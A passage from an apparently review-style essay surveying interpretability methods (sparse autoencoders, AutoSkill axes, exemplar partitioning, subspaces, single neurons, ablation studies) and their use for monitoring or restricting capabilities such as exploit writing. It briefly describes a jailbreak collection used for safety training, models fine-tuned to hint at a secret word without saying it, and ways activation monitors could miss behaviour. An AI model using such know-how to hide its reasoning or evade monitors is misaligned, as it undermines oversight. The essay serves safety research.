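There is also evidence that SAEs can find features for what a model is doing, as well as what a text is about. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma 2 2B tasks that relied mainly on instructions or examples in the prompt. In one task, the prompt gives arbitrary labels to sets of words, so knowing what the words normally mean doesn't help. For example, if "produce" and "smell" together are labeled "find", the model has to answer "find" when both words appear among several others.

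For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected a set of features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, even though the prompts' words and answers varied. They ablated each set and compared the result with ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity. They used only prompts that the model originally got right, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives the results for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features.

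| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy without them | Average accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Giving the label for a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

This is good evidence for the causal test, because small sets of features strongly affected whether the model succeeded. But the choice of SAE mattered, since accuracy on the word-label task was still 76.5% after ablating 25 features from an SAE trained with the older penalty on active features.

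The features are less likely to pass the specific test, because the sets overlap. Four of the five copying features are also in the word-label set, and these four make up 40% of the two sets' combined members. They may serve an operation that both tasks use, such as looking up something earlier in the prompt. Ablating the word-label features would therefore probably damage copying too. None of the features for the four tasks were among those for recalling which country a city is in, but Hoang and colleagues used a different method to select the recall features.

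Hoang and colleagues measured how ablating each feature changed the model's scores for every possible next token. They could classify the pattern for 80 of the task features across three SAEs. For 74, the effects were diffuse or too complex to reduce to a few directions, and only three features pushed the output in one consistent direction.

That makes sense for an operation such as copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to favour different tokens. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a direction represents a concept if adding it makes that concept more likely in the output. A copying feature could fail this test even if the model couldn't copy without it. Researchers looking for capabilities should therefore measure how ablation changes task success, and not rely on whether steering makes particular words more likely.

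## Skill axes, regions and neurons drawn from the model itself

SAEs learn features without labels, but they assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one long list. Several other methods start from different assumptions, and some of their supporters also don't want to start from human categories such as summarisation. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, argue that a human-written list of skills imposes the same categories on every model, even though two models may organise the same material differently. They think the categories used to change a model's behaviour should come from that model.

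### How AutoSkill finds its axes

The AutoSkill method starts with a pool of 50,000 worked solutions to maths problems. It runs the model on each solution and joins the activations from all the layers into one list per token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so its list has 131,072 numbers. AutoSkill then averages the lists over all the tokens in a solution to get one point $a_i$ for solution $i$.

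Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these points vary most. The first axis is the unit vector $w_1$ that maximizes the variance of $a_i \cdot w_1$. Each later axis is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier axes.

To name an axis, AutoSkill ranks the solutions by the cosine between $a_i$ and the axis, then shows the highest- and lowest-ranked ones to GPT-5, which describes how the two groups differ. Kang and colleagues treat each end of an axis as a separate skill.

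| Axis | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic calculus derivations vs conceptual discrete reasoning | Combinatorial strategy proofs vs symbolic calculus computations |
| 2 | Elementary numeric computation vs advanced theoretical analysis | Elementary numeric computation vs abstract theorem reasoning |
| 3 | Short arithmetic answers vs long rigorous proofs | Abstract proof arguments vs concrete numeric and geometric work |

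The two models produced different axes from the same solutions. Llama had an axis from rigorous to speculative reasoning, with no clear counterpart in Qwen. But some of the difference may come from GPT-5's wording, since the two models' second axes look much alike. Correlating the solutions' scores on one model's axis with their scores on the other's would be a more direct comparison.

Kang and colleagues also compared the axes with school subjects. Number theory and calculus separated fairly well along the second axis, but subjects didn't separate along the first, which contrasted symbolic derivations with analysis in words. This is mildly encouraging for capability-level oversight, because a capability is more like a procedure than a subject. But the first axis might only reflect how many symbols a solution contains.

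PCA also favours whatever is common in the data. If a share $p$ of the solutions use some capability, and using it shifts the average activation by a distance $\delta$, the shift adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. A capability used in half the solutions adds $0.25\delta^2$, about 250 times more than one used in a thousandth of them. Exploit writing is probably rare in any general sample of text, so AutoSkill could easily miss it.

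The names need checking too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an AI agent that tests a label for an SAE feature by writing 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and then revises the label. One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French. A revised label scored best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which LLM wrote the labels. However, up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would score best 80% of the time by chance. The French example is still a good reason to distrust names like AutoSkill's, which come from reading extreme examples once.

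### Useful axes with uncertain meanings

Kang and colleagues judged the axes mainly by whether they help choose training data. They first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions from each end of ten axes. The results of these 20 small runs predicted the results of full-sized runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. They then trained on a larger set of solutions from the most promising end.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen 2.5 3B got right after training on about 10,000 examples. STAT, the competing method based on human-defined skills, identifies which skills a model lacks and supplies training examples for them. In the version shown, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples.

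| Training data | MATH-500 (varied problems) | GSM8K (school problems) | AMC (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.00 | 86.00 | 20.00 |
| Human-defined skills | 59.00 | 85.00 | 25.00 |
| AutoSkill | 60.75 | 84.50 | 28.01 |

The reported gains of up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC are relative to random selection. AutoSkill beat the human-defined skills by only 1.75 and 3.01 percentage points. Kang and colleagues also appear to have scored the small runs on MATH-500, which would give AutoSkill a slight advantage there. On Llama, with 1,000 training examples, AutoSkill raised the AMC score from 5.57 to 6.75, while LIMO, a hand-selected dataset, raised it to 9.25.

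These results suggest that the axes sort solutions in a way that matters for training. When Kang and colleagues sorted the same pool with a text-embedding model, no group beat random selection by even one percentage point on average. But an axis can be useful even if its name is wrong. Training on the "long rigorous proofs" end of an axis might help because those solutions are longer or contain fewer mistakes, whether or not the model has a distinct skill for proofs.

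The steering experiment has a similar problem. Kang and colleagues pushed Llama's activations in both directions along its first axis while it answered MATH-500 questions.

| Steering | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.38% | 71.00% |
| Towards the positive end, strength 0.2 | 43.12% | 75.79% |
| Towards the negative end, strength 0.3 | 41.34% | 74.20% |
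| Towards the positive end, strength 0.5 | 40.12% | 72.54% |
| Towards the negative end, strength 0.5 | 39.75% | 73.14% |

Steering towards either end of the axis raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was right. If the ends were two different skills, one would expect each push to help on some problems and hurt on others. The output's entropy fell with steering towards the positive end and rose with steering towards the negative end, so the axis does affect the output. Steering along random directions would help show how much of the improvement depends on this axis.

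A second case study compared human categories of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Kang and colleagues collected 1,494 jailbreaks from 32 papers and found that kinds of attack that read very differently often had similar activations in Mistral 7B. But their plot shows only two dimensions, and attacks that overlap there might be far apart in the others. They also chose 100 jailbreaks that were spread out in 25 dimensions and used them for safety training. The trained model refused 498 of 2,000 new jailbreaks, compared with 461 after training on a random selection.

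### Dividing activation space into regions

AutoSkill scores each activation on every axis, while *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds a partition, which puts each activation in exactly one category. The method subtracts a typical activation from each new one and scales the result to length 1. The first activation becomes an exemplar, a fixed reference point. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. Building stops once a whole batch of text produces no new regions.

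The method needs roughly a thousandth as much text as a comparable SAE. Rumbelow tested whether the best-matching region could detect each of 500 concepts, such as references to debugging. The average AUROC was 0.937, against 0.911 for the best-matching SAE features and 0.946 for labelled probes. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a method detects anything beyond vocabulary.

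Exemplar Partitioning did better on a task where the text didn't contain the answer. Other researchers had fine-tuned 21 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow built a partition for each copy from 500 of its conversations, using only the two fixed formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. She then ran the original Gemma on the same conversations and looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned copy but none from the original.

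To read a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, matched the region's average. In 17 of the 21 copies, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four tokens. In two more, the top tokens included related words, such as "novels" for "book". She found nothing for "rock" or "salt". The vocabulary is so large that 17 matches could hardly be luck. The original model was also given any hints in the conversations, so those hints can't easily explain the new regions. However, a secret word is much simpler than a capability. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the change, and someone who didn't know the word would have to decide which region and token to trust.

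Partitions are weak for capability monitoring mainly because the strongest feature in an activation determines its region. Suppose every activation has a topic feature of strength 3 and a capability feature of strength 1, all in perpendicular directions. Two activations that share a topic but use different capabilities have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, while two that share a capability but have different topics have a cosine of 1/10 = 0.1, so the partition will group by topic. Smaller regions eventually separate the capabilities, but only within each topic. Summarising a medical note and summarising a contract would end up in different regions, and nothing in the partition would link them.

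The Gaussian regions of Shafran and colleagues partly solve this, because they also record where an activation lies within its region. Each activation is approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions that apply only in that region, and $z$ is the activation's position along them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region centres on the word "National". One of its local directions promotes words such as "League" and "Football", while another promotes "Commission" and "Committee".

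A region can isolate a category that a single cut-off along a direction can't. Suppose ordinary code, authorised security testing and malicious exploits lie at 0, 1 and 2 along some direction. A probe with a cut-off of 0.5 flags both security testing and exploits, but a region centred on 1 can pick out security testing alone. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because in thousands of dimensions another direction might also isolate security testing. The local directions matter more, because each needs a consistent meaning only within its own region.

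Shafran and colleagues tested whether their regions affect the model's answers by swapping parts of activations. For facts such as which continent a city is in, Gemma 2 2B scored about 86 with either the full description or only the centres, compared with 71.7 for SAE features. On a task that required tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the full description scored 80, but the centres alone scored only 39. So the region carried the facts about the city, while tracking the answer depended on variation inside the region. If capabilities are more like tracking an answer than knowing a city's continent, a monitor that checks only which region an activation is in will miss much of the relevant information.

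Most of Gemma's regions concentrated on particular words, especially when there were many regions, while most of Llama's covered broad themes, even with 32,000 regions. A concept often spans several regions. When an LLM compared regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

### Subspaces that act like variables

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the dimensions of activation space into subspaces, rather than dividing the activations into groups. Each activation then has a component in every subspace, which suits overlapping labels better than placing each activation in a single group.

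They first observe that many features exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "a". A group of such features works like a variable in a computer program, which holds one value at a time. Since superposition does little harm among features that never occur together, a model can pack each group into a small subspace and keep different groups perpendicular.

To find the subspaces, Huang and Hahn rotate the activations and divide the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block, they measure the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour and adjust the rotation to reduce these distances. If two variables have 50 possible values each, a block that contains just one of them has 50 clusters, so most activations have a close neighbour. Close neighbours are rarer in a block that mixes the two variables, because it has up to 2,500 clusters. When two blocks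 still carry much of the same information, the method merges them.

In GPT-2, for one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces held the word itself, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences). Huang and Hahn also used five cases where earlier research had identified the information GPT-2 uses. They measured how concentrated the effect of swapping that information was in one subspace. On a scale where 1 means a single subspace has all the effect, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. The SAE clusters did better than their method on two of the five tests before any adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance.

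Their experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B comes closer to capabilities. The prompt falsely says that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks for the field again. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training, and on prompts of this kind it copied about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then patched one subspace at a time, using activations from prompts with a made-up name. In one version the made-up name replaced both mentions of Planck, so the model had no fact to recall. In the other it replaced only the first mention, so the false statement was no longer about Planck.

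Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the first version made the model copy every time, while patching it from the second had no clear effect. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern, affecting copying but not recall. This is good evidence for both the causal and the specific tests, and the method found these subspaces without being given copying or recall as targets. The two operations also correspond loosely to human categories, since extracting information from a document relies on copying and answering from memory relies on recall. The experiment covers only small models and one kind of conflict, and Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller subspaces.

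### The revived case for single neurons

All these methods replace the model's own parts with a new description. Researchers had hoped to read the neurons directly, but many gave up because neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that each one responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemanticity.

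In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a mistake. He had helped find some of the original examples. He now argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where he had originally found almost none.

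Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures in language models arise because neurons come to detect more things during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the change, but the definition of "one job" also matters. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many of these weak responses are counted.

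*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, which is also why it hides feature absorption in SAEs. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

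A neuron can be described by what activates it and by the fixed pattern it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines those added patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates, published by the research group Transluce, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even so, a monitor that used the John neuron to detect password cracking would also raise false alerts in Bible study.

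Readable neurons may not explain complicated behaviour. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same article cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

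The number of neurons involved makes this objection more serious. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even the sparse model that Tigges and colleagues studied kept 320 neurons per layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, or 12.8 million activations over a 1,000-token answer. Someone who could read all of them would still have to work out which combinations amount to writing an exploit. Shone and Dunlap met a small version of this problem. The neurons behind a fact were usually related to it, but making the model get the fact wrong generally required changing many of them.

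The new evidence on neurons is compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, a probe on the residual stream faces the interference that Garg and colleagues calculated, but a monitor that reads neurons may largely avoid it.

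Another approach decomposes the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed two versions of it in 2025. It expresses a model's weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. This is attractive for capability thresholds because whether a model has a capability depends on its weights. In the latest result that Linsefors cites, a Goodfire method called VPD found fewer active pieces in a model's neuron layers than there were neurons. She takes this as evidence against superposition there, since a model that packed extra features into its neurons should need more pieces than neurons. But the count would also be low if the method merged distinct pieces. Nobody has yet matched a set of pieces to a capability as broad as summarisation.

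### Rules that have to cover every model

Kang and colleagues may well be right that categories drawn from a model itself are better for changing that model. Oversight, however, requires categories that work across models, because a threshold such as OpenAI's for cybersecurity has to mean the same thing for every model it covers. A rule about Llama's eighth axis would be meaningless for Qwen, and might stop applying to Llama after its next round of training.

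Rumbelow measured how well one model's regions match another's. She built partitions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B from the same 2,352 prompts, half of them harmful. For each Gemma region, she took the prompt that had created it and found the Llama region where that prompt fell. She then checked where the prompt that had created the Llama region fell in Gemma. If it fell in the original region, the two regions matched. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 34.5% of Gemma's regions had a match in the base models and 32.4% in the versions trained to follow instructions. But for regions that contained only harmful prompts, the figure rose from 18.7% in the base models to 43.9% in the instruction-trained ones. Instruction training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, seems to have made the two models' categories more alike on one distinction, between harmful and harmless prompts.

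Native categories may therefore converge where developers train their models to make the same distinction, and stay different elsewhere. In that case, a rule would have to keep its human wording, and each developer would have to show which axes, regions or neurons in its own model correspond to writing exploits. The developer would also have to repeat this work after each retraining, because the secret-word experiments show that fine-tuning can create new regions.

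## Ablation experiments on whether capabilities use separate parts

A developer could restrict exploit writing by switching off the neurons or attention heads behind it, if other abilities don't need the same parts. To test this with ablation, researchers find the parts that matter most for one task, interfere with them, and measure how well the model does on other tasks. In the largest experiment of this kind, broad domains such as formal and social reasoning depended on largely different neurons. But the amount of separation varies a lot with the method, and some parts seem to serve almost everything a model does.

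### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) took its categories from neuroscience. The human brain has distinct networks for language, for formal reasoning such as maths and logic, and for reasoning about physical objects and other people's minds. The paper assigned 46 tasks to these four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Neuroscientists haven't tested many of these tasks directly, so some assignments are educated guesses about which network people would use. The six models tested had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from four families.

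Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. "86 + 15 =" goes with "86 + 16 =", for example, and a question about how Ali feels after winning a competition goes with one about losing it. For each pair, Han and colleagues ran the model on both versions and gave every neuron a score:

$$\text{score} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times g$$

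Here $z$ is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and $g$ is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer rises with that activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "the keys" and 0.5 after "the key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron whose activation differs between "keys" and "key" but has no influence on the verb scores zero. This technique, attribution patching, estimates the effect of activation patching on each neuron for all neurons at once, which avoids testing more than a million of them separately.

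For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so two lists share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. They don't report what share of all the listed neurons serves several domains, and the 6% is the nearest substitute. It is small but well above the 0.1% or so that two random lists would share.

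The researchers ran the ablation experiment on every ordered pair of different tasks, 46 × 45 = 2,070 in all. For each pair, they altered the neurons listed for the source task while the model worked on the target task. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the other version of the target problem, so a neuron that helps the model tell 86 + 15 from 86 + 16 would push it towards the wrong sum. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

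| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly affects the average fall of 25.9 points because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Some of those pairs consist of nearly identical tasks, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two written in words. If all four domains counted equally, the average fall would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns wasn't statistically significant.

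The models agreed fairly well on which task pairs ranked highest and lowest. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation. When Han and colleagues ranked the task pairs by damage, the average tau between two models was 0.59, so two models put roughly 80% of comparisons in the same order. When the pairs were ranked by neuron overlap, the average was 0.70. This agreement is encouraging for rules that have to cover every model, especially since AutoSkill found noticeably different axes in Llama and Qwen.

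### Whether the domains are really kinds of computation

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to subject matter. To check, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.78. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity gave 0.39 with sentence embeddings and 0.12 with word counts. Wording therefore explains some of the grouping but not most of it.

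They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning ones. The neurons for language were separate from those for everything else, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. This suggests that the divisions appear only in models that can solve the problems. The evidence is a little weakened by the fact that GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem. The method looks for neurons behind a change of answer, so it had little to find in those cases.

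The similarity checks compared prompts but not answers. All the neuron scores come from the position just before the answer, where a neuron that helps output digits could matter for every arithmetic task and for the many code tasks that end in a number. Some of the separation between domains could therefore come from differences in the kind of output. This can't explain all of it, since the logic tasks belong to the same domain and have quite different answers, but controlling directly for the kind of output would help.

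The bigger limitation for capability-level oversight is that the domains are so broad. Writing an exploit and writing the patch for it would presumably both count as formal reasoning, and the study found that tasks within a domain share neurons. If arithmetic and code overlap, two kinds of programming probably overlap more. The 46 tasks also don't include summarising or translating a document, and each needs only a short answer.

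### Why a coarser study found no match

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for similar divisions and found almost none. They took 53 skills from cognitive science, grouped under memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They then used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the skills needed for each of up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.

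They then pruned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least to it. Their units, called modules, were whole weight matrices, of which each layer has seven. A matrix counted as important to a dataset if many of its weights survived and accuracy changed little. To connect a skill $s$ to a matrix $m$, they added up over all the datasets:

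$$B_{sm} = \sum_{d} (\text{questions in } d \text{ that need } s) \times (\text{importance of } m \text{ to } d)$$

Skills connected to similar matrices formed communities. The adjusted Rand index between these communities and the four human groups stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and level of pruning, so the match was about what chance would produce.

Bhandari and colleagues also found communities among the matrices, each with its own mix of skills. But fine-tuning only the matrices matched to a dataset's skills gave no clear advantage over fine-tuning a random selection, and fine-tuning everything worked best. The randomly selected matrices were of the same type as the matched ones and only one or two layers away, so they may have been close substitutes.

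The two studies mostly measure different things. In the models that Han and colleagues used, a layer typically has around 28,000 neurons, and a task's list includes an average of about 28 of them per layer. Each of the four domains could have its own 28 neurons in the same layer, and the layer's weight matrices would still look equally important to all four. Han and colleagues observed something close to this, with the neurons for different domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

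The formula for $B_{sm}$ also makes some skills impossible to separate. If every dataset requires planning exactly as often as reasoning, the two skills get identical connections whatever happens inside the model. Multiple-choice questions often require both. The list of skills includes echoic memory, the brief memory of a sound, which a written question can hardly test.

So the older study is good evidence that weight matrices are too coarse for a capability map, but much weaker evidence about neurons. Some real disagreement remains, because Bhandari and colleagues conclude that LLMs spread their knowledge widely instead of dividing it into modules. The ablations by Han and colleagues are more direct evidence on that question, but they used newer and larger models, which might be more modular.

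### Choosing attention heads for their separateness

In *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, Li and Li (2026) deliberately look for parts that affect one skill but not others. Their method, DISCO, selects attention heads for four visual skills: counting objects, judging positions, comparing sizes and comparing distances.

For each question, they edited the image to change the right answer, for example from four people to some other number. They then used activation patching, one head at a time, to measure how far each head moved the model towards the edited image's answer. A head that only outputs the letter B would look essential to counting whenever B was the correct option, so they used both written-out options ("4 people") and lettered ones, with images in the style of photographs, cartoons and oil paintings. A head's score is its average effect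 multiplied by the share of questions on which the effect was in the right direction. A head that works in only one format therefore loses most of its score.

DISCO assigns a head to counting if its counting score passes a minimum and is at least $\lambda$ times its highest score on any other skill. For each skill, it then picks the $\lambda$ that gives the best separability:

$$\text{separability} = e_{\text{target}} - \max_{\text{other skills}} e$$

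Here $e$ is the percentage of answers that change when researchers interfere with the selected heads, minus the percentage that change when they interfere with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Suppose that interfering with the counting heads changes 50% of counting answers, 20% of position answers, 12% of size answers and 9% of distance answers, while interfering with random heads changes 5% of each. Subtracting the random-head effect leaves net effects of 45, 15, 7 and 4, so separability is 45 − 15 = 30. Net effects of 75 on counting and 45 on position would also give 30, so the score needs to be read alongside the net effects on the other skills.

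Li and Li averaged the results of two interventions. One copies in outputs from the edited image, and the other sets the heads' outputs to zero or weakly reverses them.

| Model | DISCO | Best earlier method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.40 | 3.60 | 24.80 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.58 | 14.20 | 18.38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.03 | 6.28 | 13.75 |

These gains are large partly because the earlier methods scored so low. DISCO also has an advantage because it chooses heads to maximise the same measure used to evaluate it, although the final scores come from questions that it did not use for selection. It did poorly in a few cases. When Li and Li erased the position heads in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, separability was negative, at −4.09 and −3.81, which means some other skill declined more than position did.

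When Li and Li used a simpler selection rule, taking the 20 highest-scoring heads for each skill in Qwen2.5-VL, average separability was −4.69. This suggests that the heads that matter most to a skill often matter to other skills too, and that DISCO succeeds largely by leaving them out. A monitor or restriction based on DISCO's heads might be fairly specific, but it would probably be incomplete because it would ignore shared heads that the skill also depends on.

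The answer format also mattered a great deal. Heads that Li and Li chose using only questions with written-out options scored 40.06 on such questions and 6.67 on lettered ones. Heads they chose using both formats scored 32.53 and 14.91, respectively, and only 10.78 on true-or-false questions, which they had not used to choose the heads.

### Combining two skills

Some tasks need two of these skills, such as counting the apples to the left of a box. Li and Li define composability to test whether the heads for the two skills contribute different things:

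$$\text{composability} = E(H_A \cup H_B) - \max\{E(H_A \cup R_B),\; E(H_B \cup R_A)\}$$

$H_A$ and $H_B$ are the sets of heads for skills A and B, and $E$ is the percentage of answers that go from right to wrong when a given set of heads is erased. $R_A$ and $R_B$ are random sets of heads, the same sizes as $H_A$ and $H_B$ respectively, so every term involves the same number of heads. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

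| Invented case | Counting heads plus random ones | Position heads plus random ones | Both skills' heads | Composability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each set does part of the work | 28 | 31 | 40 | 9 |
| The task fails without either set | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Either set can do the whole job | 5 | 5 | 60 | 55 |

The measure is meant for the first case and can mislead in the others. If a task strictly needs both skills, erasing either set ruins it and also erasing the other does no further damage, so composability is zero even though the two sets do different jobs. Composability is very high if the sets do the same job and serve as backups for each other. A positive score on its own therefore doesn't show whether the sets do different jobs or partly back each other up.

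DISCO had the highest average composability on all three models, at 6.33, 8.14 and 3.27, but its scores varied widely across tasks. On tasks combining position and size, it scored 12.82 with Qwen2.5-VL and 13.65 with Qwen3-VL, but it scored only −1.53 on counting with position in Gemma 4 and −2.12 on distance with size in Qwen2.5-VL. Some pairs of skills probably combine roughly as Li and Li hoped. Individual ablation results for tasks with several steps would help to show which pairs do.

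### Parts that several abilities need

DISCO sets shared parts aside, but a developer who wants to restrict a capability has to know what those parts do. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the parts a model uses to rate a text from 1 to 5 and the parts it uses to give a verdict, such as yes or no, on the same text. They took the parts common to both tasks as the core of the model's judging ability.

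In Gemma-3-12B, this core included three attention heads. Ablating them cut accuracy on a clinical knowledge test from 79% to 63%, while ablating three random heads left it at about 80%. The same ablation of the core heads lowered scores on abstract algebra from 47% to 29% and on physics from 52% to 38%. A restriction on judging would therefore have damaged this model's performance on medical questions, even though the names of the two capabilities don't suggest a connection.

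It is less clear how unusual Gemma-3-12B is. Qwen2.5-7B had one such head, and ablating it lowered the clinical score only from 78% to 77%. The other three models had no heads in the common core, so they could not be tested this way. When Feldhus and colleagues removed the whole core, including entire blocks of neurons, four of the five models generally lost no more knowledge than they did from removing random parts of the same size. They call these models modular, but the random control is very destructive. Qwen2.5-7B's clinical score fell from 78% to 48% without the core and to about 20% without the random parts. The effect of removing the core was therefore hardly specific, since it lowered the score by 30 points, even though the control did more damage.

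Gemma-3-12B's lower scores on the three multiple-choice tests may not reflect lost knowledge. When the model had to complete a factual statement without any options, ablating the same three heads only reduced its accuracy from 60.3% to 60.0%. The heads may help the model compare options or pick one, which resembles grading. But ablation had almost no effect on two other tests that require yes-or-no or true-or-false answers, so the heads' role must be narrower than choosing between answers in general.

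Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a much more extreme kind of sharing in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They use "neuron" to mean any single channel of a weight matrix, including those in attention. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, maths, programming and a multilingual task, and averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the response. They selected the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts. They then switched off more and more of these, starting with the most active, until performance collapsed.

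The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had only 30 of these "keystone neurons" out of 1,245,184, and the instruction-trained version had 90. Setting those 90 to zero reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, including general knowledge (from 71.3%) and programming (from 53.2%). Setting 90 random neurons to zero left those two scores at 70.6% and 54.5%. Five different groups of prompts produced fairly similar sets of keystone neurons, with an average overlap of 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

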